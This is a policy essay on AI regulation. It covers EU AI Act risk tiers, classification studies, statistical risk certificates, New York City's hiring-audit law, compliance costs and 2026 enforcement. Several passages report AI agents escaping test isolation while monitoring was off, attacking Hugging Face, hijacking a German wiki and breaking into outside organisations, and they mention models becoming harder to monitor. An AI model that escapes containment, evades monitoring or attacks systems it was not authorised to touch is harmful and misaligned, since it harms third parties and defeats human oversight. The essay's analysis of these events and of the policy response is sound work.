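A black swan is by definition something nobody predicted, so a rule cannot tell developers to test for it. Howell raised much the same objection to risk management. Kolt's answer is to use several unrelated safeguards, so that one failure does not defeat them all, and to keep trying new ones. Neither step depends on guessing the particular disaster. OpenAI's tests relied heavily on isolating the agents, and when the isolation failed, the monitoring that should have caught them was off. Researchers had been predicting for years that agents would cheat and escape their tests, so these events were not black swans.

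### Evidence that could change minds

Years without a disaster would show little about the risk of catastrophe. Near misses are far more informative. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. If there were about 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the first expert would expect ten near misses a year and the second only one. A year with ten would be more than a million times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. Nobody knows the true ratio for AI, and counting near misses requires companies to report them. A duty to report incidents would therefore supply evidence that both sides need.

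Sceptics should take loss of control more seriously if agents begin to do original research that expert reviewers accept, which is what Kapoor and colleagues are testing, or if agents carry out an attack that nobody ordered while all of a company's normal safeguards are running. OpenAI found in a later test that its customer safeguards made such behaviour more than 100 times rarer, so a sceptic can still attribute July's attack to those safeguards having been turned off. People who share Christiano's fears should worry less if models become much more capable over several years while reported near misses become rarer, and if testers find that monitoring still works on models that know about it.

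Insurance could provide evidence about whether liability can compensate people for severe AI harms. The federal government has for years required American insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. If insurers produced similar prices and offered enough cover, liability would look like a more realistic alternative to advance rules. If their prices differed a hundredfold or they refused to offer cover, supporters of liability would have to rely more on regulators.

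Whether an advance rule works is the easiest of these questions to test. Kolt suggests offering rewards to people who find dangerous flaws in AI systems. Officials could vary the rewards at random, compare the discoveries with those from ordinary incident reports, and plant a few flaws to see whether anyone finds them. If paid searchers missed most of the planted flaws, the government could end the scheme after a year and spend the money on inspectors.

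## Whether risk can be classified in advance

A government can test whether an advance rule works, but even an effective rule is wasted if the law applies it to the wrong products. In a law with risk tiers, the systems with heavy duties should be more dangerous than those with none, and the people who build and buy systems must be able to tell which tier each one belongs to. Researchers have mostly studied whether people can identify the right tier, because the high-risk rules are not yet in force and nobody can compare the harm done in each tier.

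### How often the right tier is unclear

The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in industry, ran the earliest large test while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The initiative tried to classify 106 systems for business functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources, and published the results in *AI Act* (2023). It rated 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly banned, but could not decide about the other 42, so the share of high-risk systems could have been anything from 18% to 58%. Systems for some functions were easy to classify. Nine of the ten for human resources were clearly high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were clearly not. Most doubts came from undefined terms. For example, the draft law did not settle whether AI in a safety-critical function is still a "safety component" if a backup prevents harm whenever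 the AI fails. The law has changed since, and appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption.

A larger study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, followed in 2026. Five language models voted on the risk tier of products from 628 German start-ups, and two people checked the results. They could not classify 69 start-ups. Of the other 559, 25% had at least one high-risk product. The institute concludes that the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications were high-risk does not hold for German start-ups.

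That conclusion is too strong, because the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute counted each start-up by its riskiest product. The start-ups had about four products each. If every product independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of the start-ups would have at least one high-risk product. Products from the same company tend to be similar, so the true share of high-risk products is probably above 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range.

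The models' votes matched the final human decision for 89.6% of the start-ups. In 55 of the 58 disagreements, the models classified the start-up as high-risk and the reviewers put it in a lower class. The models missed no start-up that the reviewers considered high-risk, so software could be useful for a first check. However, the reviewers saw the models' output before making their own decisions, so automation bias may have increased the agreement.

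Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied the people who would have to do the classifying. They built an online questionnaire that leads from the Act's definitions to a tier, and gave it to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers watched 11 of them classify their own projects, which included software that detects fights on trains from camera footage. The other 67 worked alone. The study does not report how many answers were wrong, but it explains why people went wrong or got stuck:

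- They could not interpret terms such as "AI system" and "safety component". The AI Act and the EU's machinery law define a safety component differently, so an engineer who knew one definition could misapply the other.
- They did not know the product laws in Annex I well enough to say whether a product needed an outside assessment. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had trouble with particular questions, and nine of these named this one.
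- They could not classify products that were unfinished or had many functions, because they could not say what the product was for.
- Some thought about how people might misuse a system when the question was about its intended use, and so wrongly concluded that it was banned.

Only half of those in the observed group who answered a follow-up survey felt confident classifying a system with the questionnaire. They had explanations and examples, so a small company with only the text of the Act would probably do worse. Schnitzer and colleagues found that people consulted worked examples more than any other help, and they recommend an official catalogue of such examples.

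The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) provide many such examples. The draft appeared in May, but the guidelines were due by 2 February, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. Examples can settle what a term means, but classifying a product may also require facts that they don't provide. A program that predicts when machines will need repair may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk in a wind farm, and its maker may sell it to both.

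### Error rates and scale

Even when everyone agrees on a system's tier, the tier may not match the risk. Suppose a popular tool harms 1 in 100,000 of its 10 million users, while a small company's tool harms 1 in 100 of its 1,000 users. The popular tool harms 100 people and the small company's tool harms 10. Classifying systems by use leaves out both how often a tool harms its users and how many users it has. If the popular tool is a companion chatbot and the small company's tool ranks job applicants, only the applicant-ranking tool is high-risk under the EU AI Act, even though it harms fewer people.

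The number of people harmed only partly settles which tool deserves stricter rules. Each user of the small company's tool is 1,000 times as likely to be harmed as a user of the popular one, which is a good reason to make the company repair its tool or stop selling it. The popular tool is safe for almost everyone, but halving its error rate would spare 50 people, while removing the small company's tool from the market would spare 10. The popular tool mainly needs monitoring that can find 100 cases of harm among 10 million users.

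The AI Act makes scale a factor when the Commission decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list. The original draft already included the number of people a system might affect among the factors, according to the commentary *AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021). But once a use is on the list, that number does not change the tier of a particular product. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, uses scale directly by placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar threshold for AI would not help with a new product, which has no users yet. But after a year of sales, the company knows how many users it has and should know how often the product fails, so the law could raise or lower the company's duties then.

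Medical devices have had risk classes for decades, but serious failures still occur in the lower ones. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 American recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that could have caused death or serious injury. The FDA had put only 21 of these devices through its strictest review and had cleared 80 because they were similar to older products. A regulator that watched only the highest class would therefore have missed most of these failures. The average device in a lower class may still be less dangerous than one in the highest, since the less strict route handles far more devices.

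### Putting a number on acceptable risk

The EU AI Act leaves "acceptable" risk undefined, and *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that no major AI framework states it in measurable terms or provides a way to check it. China's chatbot tests come closest, since they require 90% of answers to be acceptable, but they set no limit on harm to people. California's frontier law specifies how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but not how unlikely a developer must make one.

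Levy and Perl propose a certificate based on statistics. A public authority would first set a maximum failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. For a car's emergency brake, these might include glare, a scratched lens and electrical noise in the camera. The developer would then take a picture in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian, make many slightly altered copies, and record the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each copy. If those values follow a bell curve, the developer can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. Repeating the test on many pictures gives an average failure rate and a margin of error. The system passes if the rate plus the margin is within the limit.

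Outsiders could repeat the test without access to the model's code, which makes the result much easier to check than a company's description of its own risk management. The difficulty is the number of pictures. Under the statistical rule that Levy and Perl use, a tester who accepts a 1% chance of being wrong needs

number of test cases = 2.3 ÷ margin²

| Margin of error | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
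| 5 percentage points | about 920 |
| 1 percentage point | about 23,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | about 2.3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The method is practical for ordinary error rates. If a ranking program wrongly rejected 3% of qualified people in 23,000 test applications, the tester could certify that its true error rate was below 4%. But for the emergency brake, Levy and Perl use aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour of operation. Testing to that limit would take 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, more than any tester could collect. A more efficient method would still need about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their rule can greatly overstate the failure rate. They describe the brake test but don't report results from a real car.

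The certificate also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the test pictures represent what the car will meet on the road and that the bell curve fits. The curve often does not fit when testers add typing errors to a language model's input, and the formal guarantee is then lost. By design, the method does not cover unfairness, explainability, deliberate attacks or situations unlike those in the test. These omissions matter a great deal in recruitment, where a program that marks down disabled applicants every time, however they format their CVs, is stable and could pass.

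Engineers can misjudge a hazard in advance, even in aviation. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, Boeing rated the unwanted activation of a new flight-control function as less than catastrophic. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the function on two flights, and it repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The software had worked as specified, so a more precise test against the same specification would not have helped.

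The most useful part of the proposal is that a public authority would have to choose the limit, and this requirement doesn't depend on the bell curve. At present, each maker of a CV ranker sets its own limit and doesn't have to tell applicants what it is. If the limit were published, applicants could dispute it.

### Harms that have no unit

Some harms cannot have such a limit. The EU bans tools that infer employees' emotions, even accurate ones, because the objection is to the monitoring itself. Every monitored employee experiences the monitoring, so the probability is clear, but nobody can measure the severity because there is no unit for an affront to dignity. Damage to democracy raises a similar problem. If software deceives 50,000 voters in an election decided by 40,000 votes, those numbers help explain the result but don't measure how bad it is to have an illegitimate government.

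Budish contrasts treating risk as a quantity for experts to calculate with treating it as a judgment for the public to debate. He prefers public debate for AI because the greatest risks concern contested ideas such as justice and fairness. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, see more room for calculation. They read the Act as putting severity first and weighing possible harm against a system's purpose. That weighing explains why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion on the employee is much the same.

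Legislators can rank harms without measuring them in a common unit, and risk tiers require only a ranking. Most people would agree, for example, that losing a job through discrimination is worse than losing an email. But the ranking is a political decision, and the label "high-risk" can make it look like a measurement. A legislator who wants to ban emotion recognition at work should be able to defend the ban on grounds of dignity, without inventing a probability of injury.

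### Tools and agents without a single purpose

The EU AI Act's tiers depend on a system's intended purpose, which is easy to identify for software that ranks CVs. It is harder to identify for a general-purpose assistant, which can rank the same CVs, write a poem and correct computer code. The appliedAI Institute for Europe warns that the assumption of one intended purpose per use "might not always hold".

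Lawyers have disagreed about who determines the purpose of a general-purpose AI tool. According to DLA Piper (2026), the user does, and may take on the provider's duties by choosing a high-risk purpose, as a recruitment firm would if it scored applications with a general assistant. The Commission's draft guidelines put more of the responsibility on the provider. According to Enzai, which sells AI compliance software, the guidelines treat a tool's purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents the tool as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, so a company that advertises an assistant for "any office task" could hardly avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding recruitment there.

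This closes an obvious loophole, but a provider that does not exclude high-risk uses would have to show that one assistant meets the requirements for hiring, lending, marking exams and every other listed use. Many providers will probably exclude those uses instead, and small employers may then lose access to a tool that could have worked well with proper testing. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

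Agents are even harder to classify in advance because they choose their own intermediate steps. If a manager tells an agent to fill a vacancy by Friday, it might search for candidates, score them and send rejections, although neither the manager nor the developer told it to rank anybody. OpenAI's agents had a defined task in July 2026 and still attacked Hugging Face, so a description of their purpose would not have predicted the danger. It would be more reliable to classify agents by what they can do, such as send messages in a company's name, move money or run code on outside computers. The developer and the user can list these permissions before the agent starts and remove any it does not need.

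In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) explain why generative AI is also harder to test. Developers train a predictive system for one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay, so an independent tester can check its predictions against real outcomes, as banks' validators do. A generative model learns from text in general, so testers have no single task on which to judge it. They use benchmarks that may not resemble how customers use the model, and small changes to the instructions can alter the results. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and accepting harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes in wording.

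Wang and Barocas conclude that rules for generative models as a class tend to be broad but shallow, because the models have little in common except technical features such as the computation used to train them. They would regulate uses and effects, and rely on technical measures sparingly. Their argument is persuasive for hiring or lending, where the same law can cover a predictive ranker and a general assistant that does the same job. I find it less persuasive for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which did not involve a customer using a model.

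### Harms that nobody has foreseen

Howell argues that risk management suits older software, which engineers can make steadily more precise, but not generative AI, which produces an almost endless variety of outputs and interacts with unpredictable people and organisations. Regulators cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities, so their rules cannot prevent the harms they fail to list. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that the law should concentrate on compensating people for it.

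Howell's argument combines ignorance of how likely a harm is with ignorance of what the harm could be. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* describes cases in which people can imagine the bad outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. A regulator can still require precautions against those outcomes. Developers test models for help with biological weapons, for example, although nobody knows how likely such an attack is. Howell's conclusion applies fully only to harms that nobody has imagined, which excludes discrimination in hiring, wrongful arrests and wrongly withdrawn benefits. Insurance, Howell's preferred remedy, has the same problem, because insurers cannot easily price a harm without accident records.

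Legislators can also reply that a classification need not be permanent. The Commission can add uses to Annex III within the eight existing areas. Each addition has to wait for evidence, drafting and possible objections, so updating the list works reasonably well for slow changes but poorly for sudden ones.

Monitoring after release can find harms that tests miss. If a tool harms 1 in 100,000 users, a trial with 10,000 people has less than a 10% chance of producing a case, and a trial would need about 300,000 people to raise that chance to 95%. With 10 million users there would be about 100 cases, enough for somebody to notice a pattern if the victims know software was involved and have somewhere to report it. A company could release a new product to 10,000 people, then to 300,000, and to everyone only if no serious problem appeared. But monitoring does not protect against a harm so large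 that the first case is a disaster.

Howell is right that a list of known risks is not enough to deal with that danger. The law also needs default rules that apply before anyone has classified the system. These could require every developer of a very capable model, whatever its purpose, to keep it secure, report incidents and be able to shut it down. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should also build up their ability to regulate before the risks are unmistakable, because by then it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

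### Lists or individual assessment

A regulator could also examine each system separately, considering its error rate, number of users and the setting in which they use it. This would be more accurate than a list, but a company would not know its duties until the regulator had decided. Budish thinks flexible rules are worth the unpredictability. Companies planning a product for next year may disagree, and so may applicants who want to know their rights.

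The choice between classifying AI systems by list and assessing each one individually depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems. A list puts 150 of them in the wrong tier and costs €2,000 per system to apply, while individual assessment puts only 50 in the wrong tier and costs €50,000 per system. Individual assessment then costs an extra €48 million and corrects 100 mistakes, at €480,000 each. That would be well worth paying if the mistake left a dangerous medical program unchecked, but not if it made a harmless scheduling tool keep unnecessary records. Lists are therefore better for the great majority of systems, and individual assessment is better for the few that could do very large or irreversible harm.

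Who assesses the risk also matters. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose the method of calculation that puts their product in a lower tier. The maker of a CV ranker could truthfully report a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. But a qualified applicant who applies for 50 jobs at employers that use the ranker has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful rejection, if the errors are independent. Both figures describe the same product, and a provider that assesses itself under Article 6(3) has an incentive to use the lower one.

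South Korea lets companies ask the science ministry whether a system belongs in the top tier. The EU could add a similar process by keeping its listed uses high-risk by default and having an authority, instead of the provider, decide on exemptions within a fixed time. If the authority published its reasons, makers of similar products would often not need to ask.

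## What the rules achieve and what they cost

Putting a system in the right tier is useful only if the duties in that tier prevent enough harm to justify their cost. Very little direct evidence shows whether they do. The EU AI Act's main high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can measure their effect yet, and the laws for frontier developers are also too new to judge by results. The best direct test is in New York City, which has regulated hiring software since 2023. The other evidence comes from cost forecasts and studies of other fields, such as data protection and medical devices, and may not hold for AI.

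### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 applies to employers in New York City that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the percentage of one group that the tool selects by the percentage it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a CV ranker advances 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the ratio for women is 22.5% ÷ 30%, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the ranker.

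For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They searched as a determined applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

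Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which is the main reason so few audits appeared. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers can therefore use the same ranker while only one needs an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, falls outside it or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

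Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to auditors, some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below the rule's threshold of 0.8, so employers probably published the more flattering results.

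Published audits can also hide bias. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They found that missing information about applicants could make a failure look like a pass. Suppose a ranker advances 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women who stated their sex, a ratio of 0.9. If it also advances 150 of another 500 women who left the question blank, it advances 375 of 1,000 women in total, and the true ratio is 0.75.

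The city did little to find out what researchers could not. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore could not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

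The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources. Although it had done little to look for violations, it also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

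Nobody knows whether the law reduced discrimination, because nobody compared hiring decisions from before and after it took effect. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That choice may have protected applicants from a biased tool, but it may also have exposed them to recruiters who were more biased than the tool.

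The experience is strong evidence against letting employers decide whether a law covers them, and the EU AI Act partly avoids that mistake. Under the Act, a CV ranker is high-risk no matter how much weight the recruiter gives it, and both the provider and the employer have duties. But enforcement in Europe could easily be as weak as the city's, because most providers will check their own systems.

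### Why the standards are late

The Act's high-risk requirements depend on technical standards to explain words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient". These standards fell behind schedule, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, more than three years after the request, and the others were still in development.

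That first standard covers quality management. It can help the maker of a CV ranker organise its procedures, but it does not specify how accurate the ranker must be or which bias tests are enough. If the high-risk rules had started in August 2026, the company might have paid for one set of tests and then learned that a later standard required a different set. National authorities might also have disagreed about what counts as "appropriate" accuracy. Providers of some biometric systems would have needed an outside assessor, because they had no harmonised standards to apply.

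These are good reasons to avoid full enforcement without standards, but the EU had alternatives to postponing the rules. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to produce standards. Legislators could also have kept the original date and suspended fines for a year, as South Korea did, so that companies would at least have had to begin testing.

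The Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards, with a final deadline in case they never came. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies more certainty, but they may face the same problem in December 2027 if the remaining standards are late again. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It refers developers to the code of practice, which does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

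### Criticism of the 2026 amendments from both sides

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments did not correct this. On this view, the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. Some civil society organisations instead object that the amendments retreat from hard-won consumer and human rights, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the European research project ALFIE.

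Raposo is right that the main burden remains. The amended Act keeps the seven requirements for high-risk systems, so a company that considers them excessive has gained only a later deadline. But the Act also gives small companies a more lasting benefit by letting them match their quality management to their size.

The civil society groups are right that delay harms people. Legislators postponed the rules for the hypothetical ranking system by 16 months. At €600,000 a year, the system would cost qualified applicants €800,000 in that time. The rules would have prevented only part of that loss, perhaps a small part without standards. The groups' complaint is less convincing as a description of the whole amendment, which also banned "nudification" apps.

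A delay saves companies relatively little if they must do the same work later, and it leaves applicants without protection in the meantime. Legislators should change any duties that cost more than they achieve, and to identify those duties, they need to know what each one costs.

### What compliance costs

Many of the figures in this debate come from a single forecast in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), a report for the Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Andrea Renda and colleagues took an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, estimated how many hours each requirement would take to meet, and multiplied the hours by an average labour cost of €32 an hour.

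| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost and covers roughly 915 hours of work. It is calculated for a company that does none of this work already, so it is too high for a careful developer. But the hourly rate of €32 is low for a specialist in testing AI, and at €80 an hour the same work would cost about €73,000.

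The Commission's proposal for the AI Act gave a much lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. One reason for the difference is that the Commission treated human oversight as a cost to the system's users, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. It also assumed that companies would do some of the other work without a law.

Critics used the same study to reach far higher estimates. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank opposed to much technology regulation, estimated that a small business with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Most of this was for a quality management system, which Renda and colleagues had estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion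 over five years.

CEPS researchers replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that many companies already have a quality management system, and that those without one need to set it up only once, however many products they sell. They also objected that the economy-wide figure applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the requirements cover only high-risk systems. Both objections are sound, but a start-up with one product and no quality management system could still face a bill closer to Mueller's figure than to the Commission's. All these estimates predate the final law.

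Whether such costs are worthwhile depends heavily on how many people a system affects. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical ranker pays €29,277 for the five requirements, €330,000 to set up quality management and €71,400 a year to maintain it, or about €716,000 over five years. If the ranker's errors cost qualified applicants €3 million in that time, the rules' benefits match their cost when they prevent about a quarter of the errors.

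A competitor's ranker with the same error rate handles only 1,000 qualified applicants a year and causes €150,000 of harm over five years. Spending €716,000 would not be justified even if it prevented every error. But if the competitor needed only the €29,277 of work, preventing a fifth of the errors would justify the expense. This is a stronger argument for scaling quality management to a company's size than for exempting small companies.

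### What data-protection law did to investment and apps

These forecasts leave out products that a law deters companies from developing. The best-known evidence on this loss concerns the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compares investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. It uses the American trend to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. Relative to that trend, the number of European deals fell by about 18% and the average amount raised per deal by about 40%. The comparison removes changes that affected both places equally, but not other events that affected only Europe. The data end within six months of the law's start, when companies and investors were still working out what it required.

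A second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), covered 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

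This design is weaker in that developers sell apps worldwide, so no similar group of apps was clearly unaffected by the GDPR. Google also raised its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which may explain part of the fall. Some of the apps that disappeared may have depended on collecting data that users would not knowingly have given them. But the changes were too large to dismiss merely because some of the lost apps were bad.

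The AI Act's high-risk rules should affect innovation less overall than the GDPR does, because they cover listed uses while the GDPR covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data. But they could affect companies within those uses as much or more. Companies outside them may also pay for legal advice or avoid a market because they can't tell which tier their systems are in. The appliedAI initiative could not classify 42 of the 106 systems it examined, which suggests that such uncertainty could be common.

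The GDPR also affects the supply of data that AI developers need. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing company and found that European firms cut their data storage by 26% relative to similar American firms. The AI Act adds to this burden by requiring better data. The two laws' costs may overlap, so adding separate estimates together could count some work twice.

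### Whether regulation creates demand

Regulation can also help companies sell products if it gives buyers reliable information. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town studied this for coronary stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open, in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020). American regulators required more clinical testing before sale than European ones. European doctors' use of new stents suggested they were still learning which ones worked, while American doctors had more information from the start. Grennan and Town estimated that Europe would have benefited from more testing before sale, and that the American requirements were close to the best balance between information and delay.

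European stents already carried the CE mark, which high-risk AI systems will also carry, so the benefit came from better evidence rather than from the label. Good test results could similarly give a hospital confidence in the stroke-detection software it buys. The AI Act will give buyers that confidence only if providers test properly and buyers can see and compare the results.

Restaurant hygiene is a simpler example. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their inspection grades at the entrance. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Phillip Leslie found that customers then paid more attention to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the admissions in 2019 and found similar falls in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. A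 large salmonella outbreak before the reform had made the later figures look unusually good. Their work undermines the health claim, but not the finding that customers respond to information they can easily see. Applicants in New York City had to search company websites for bias audits, so they had little chance to respond in the same way.

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About 70% thought regulation was necessary, and 83% said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if assurances such as monitoring and independent checks were in place. But people may not act as they say they will in a survey, and many who distrust AI already use it. The evidence from stents is stronger because it is based on what doctors did.

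### European enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began using its new powers over general-purpose models within weeks of receiving them. In late August 2026 it demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, since many had published little or nothing about their training data.

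The summer's safety incidents have become the first hard case for the rules. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model reached the internet during a test and broke into three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it followed up in November by asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

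The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies, and it has not found that either broke the law. If fined 3% of turnover, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $300 million.

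The Commission must first overcome a serious legal objection, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes a test and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official's position is sensible policy, since Hugging Face's European customers were affected whether or not OpenAI intended to sell the model. But Scannell's reading is closer to the Act's wording, at least for models that no company has released. If a court agrees with him, legislators will have to amend the Act to cover dangerous tests.

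Incident reporting has a similar gap. OpenAI filed a report with the EU after its agents took over a German wiki, but no clear deadline applies when a model behaves in unintended ways without causing measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Even where the Act clearly applies, the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three civil society organisations warn that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. A developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations but reported 9 × 10²⁴ would appear to fall below the threshold for systemic risk, and the AI Office might never ask for its safety tests.

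The concern is reasonable, but European officials are better placed than those in New York City. They have only a few large developers to watch, can demand access to a model, and asked questions without waiting for a complaint. So far they have mainly collected more declarations. They would learn more by repeating some of the companies' tests and inspecting their records of computer use.

### Data that would settle the question

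Researchers need to start measuring before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. They could send matched test applications through popular CV rankers and count how often each one rejects a qualified candidate. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 test applications before the rules apply and the same number afterwards. Running the same tests on rankers sold only outside the EU would help separate the law's effect from general improvements in technology.

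The exemption for products already on sale before the deadline could provide further evidence. If many companies launched products just before the deadline, that would suggest they consider compliance expensive. This rush would also make a simple comparison of error rates misleading, because companies with the weakest products would have the most reason to hurry.

To measure costs, the Commission could pay a random sample of providers to record the hours they spend on each requirement and note which work they would have done anyway. Researchers should also track how many products companies launch, withdraw or keep out of Europe, and whether hospitals and employers buy more AI systems once they can see test results. A count of products alone would repeat the main weakness of the app study, which could not tell useful products from ones people were better off without.

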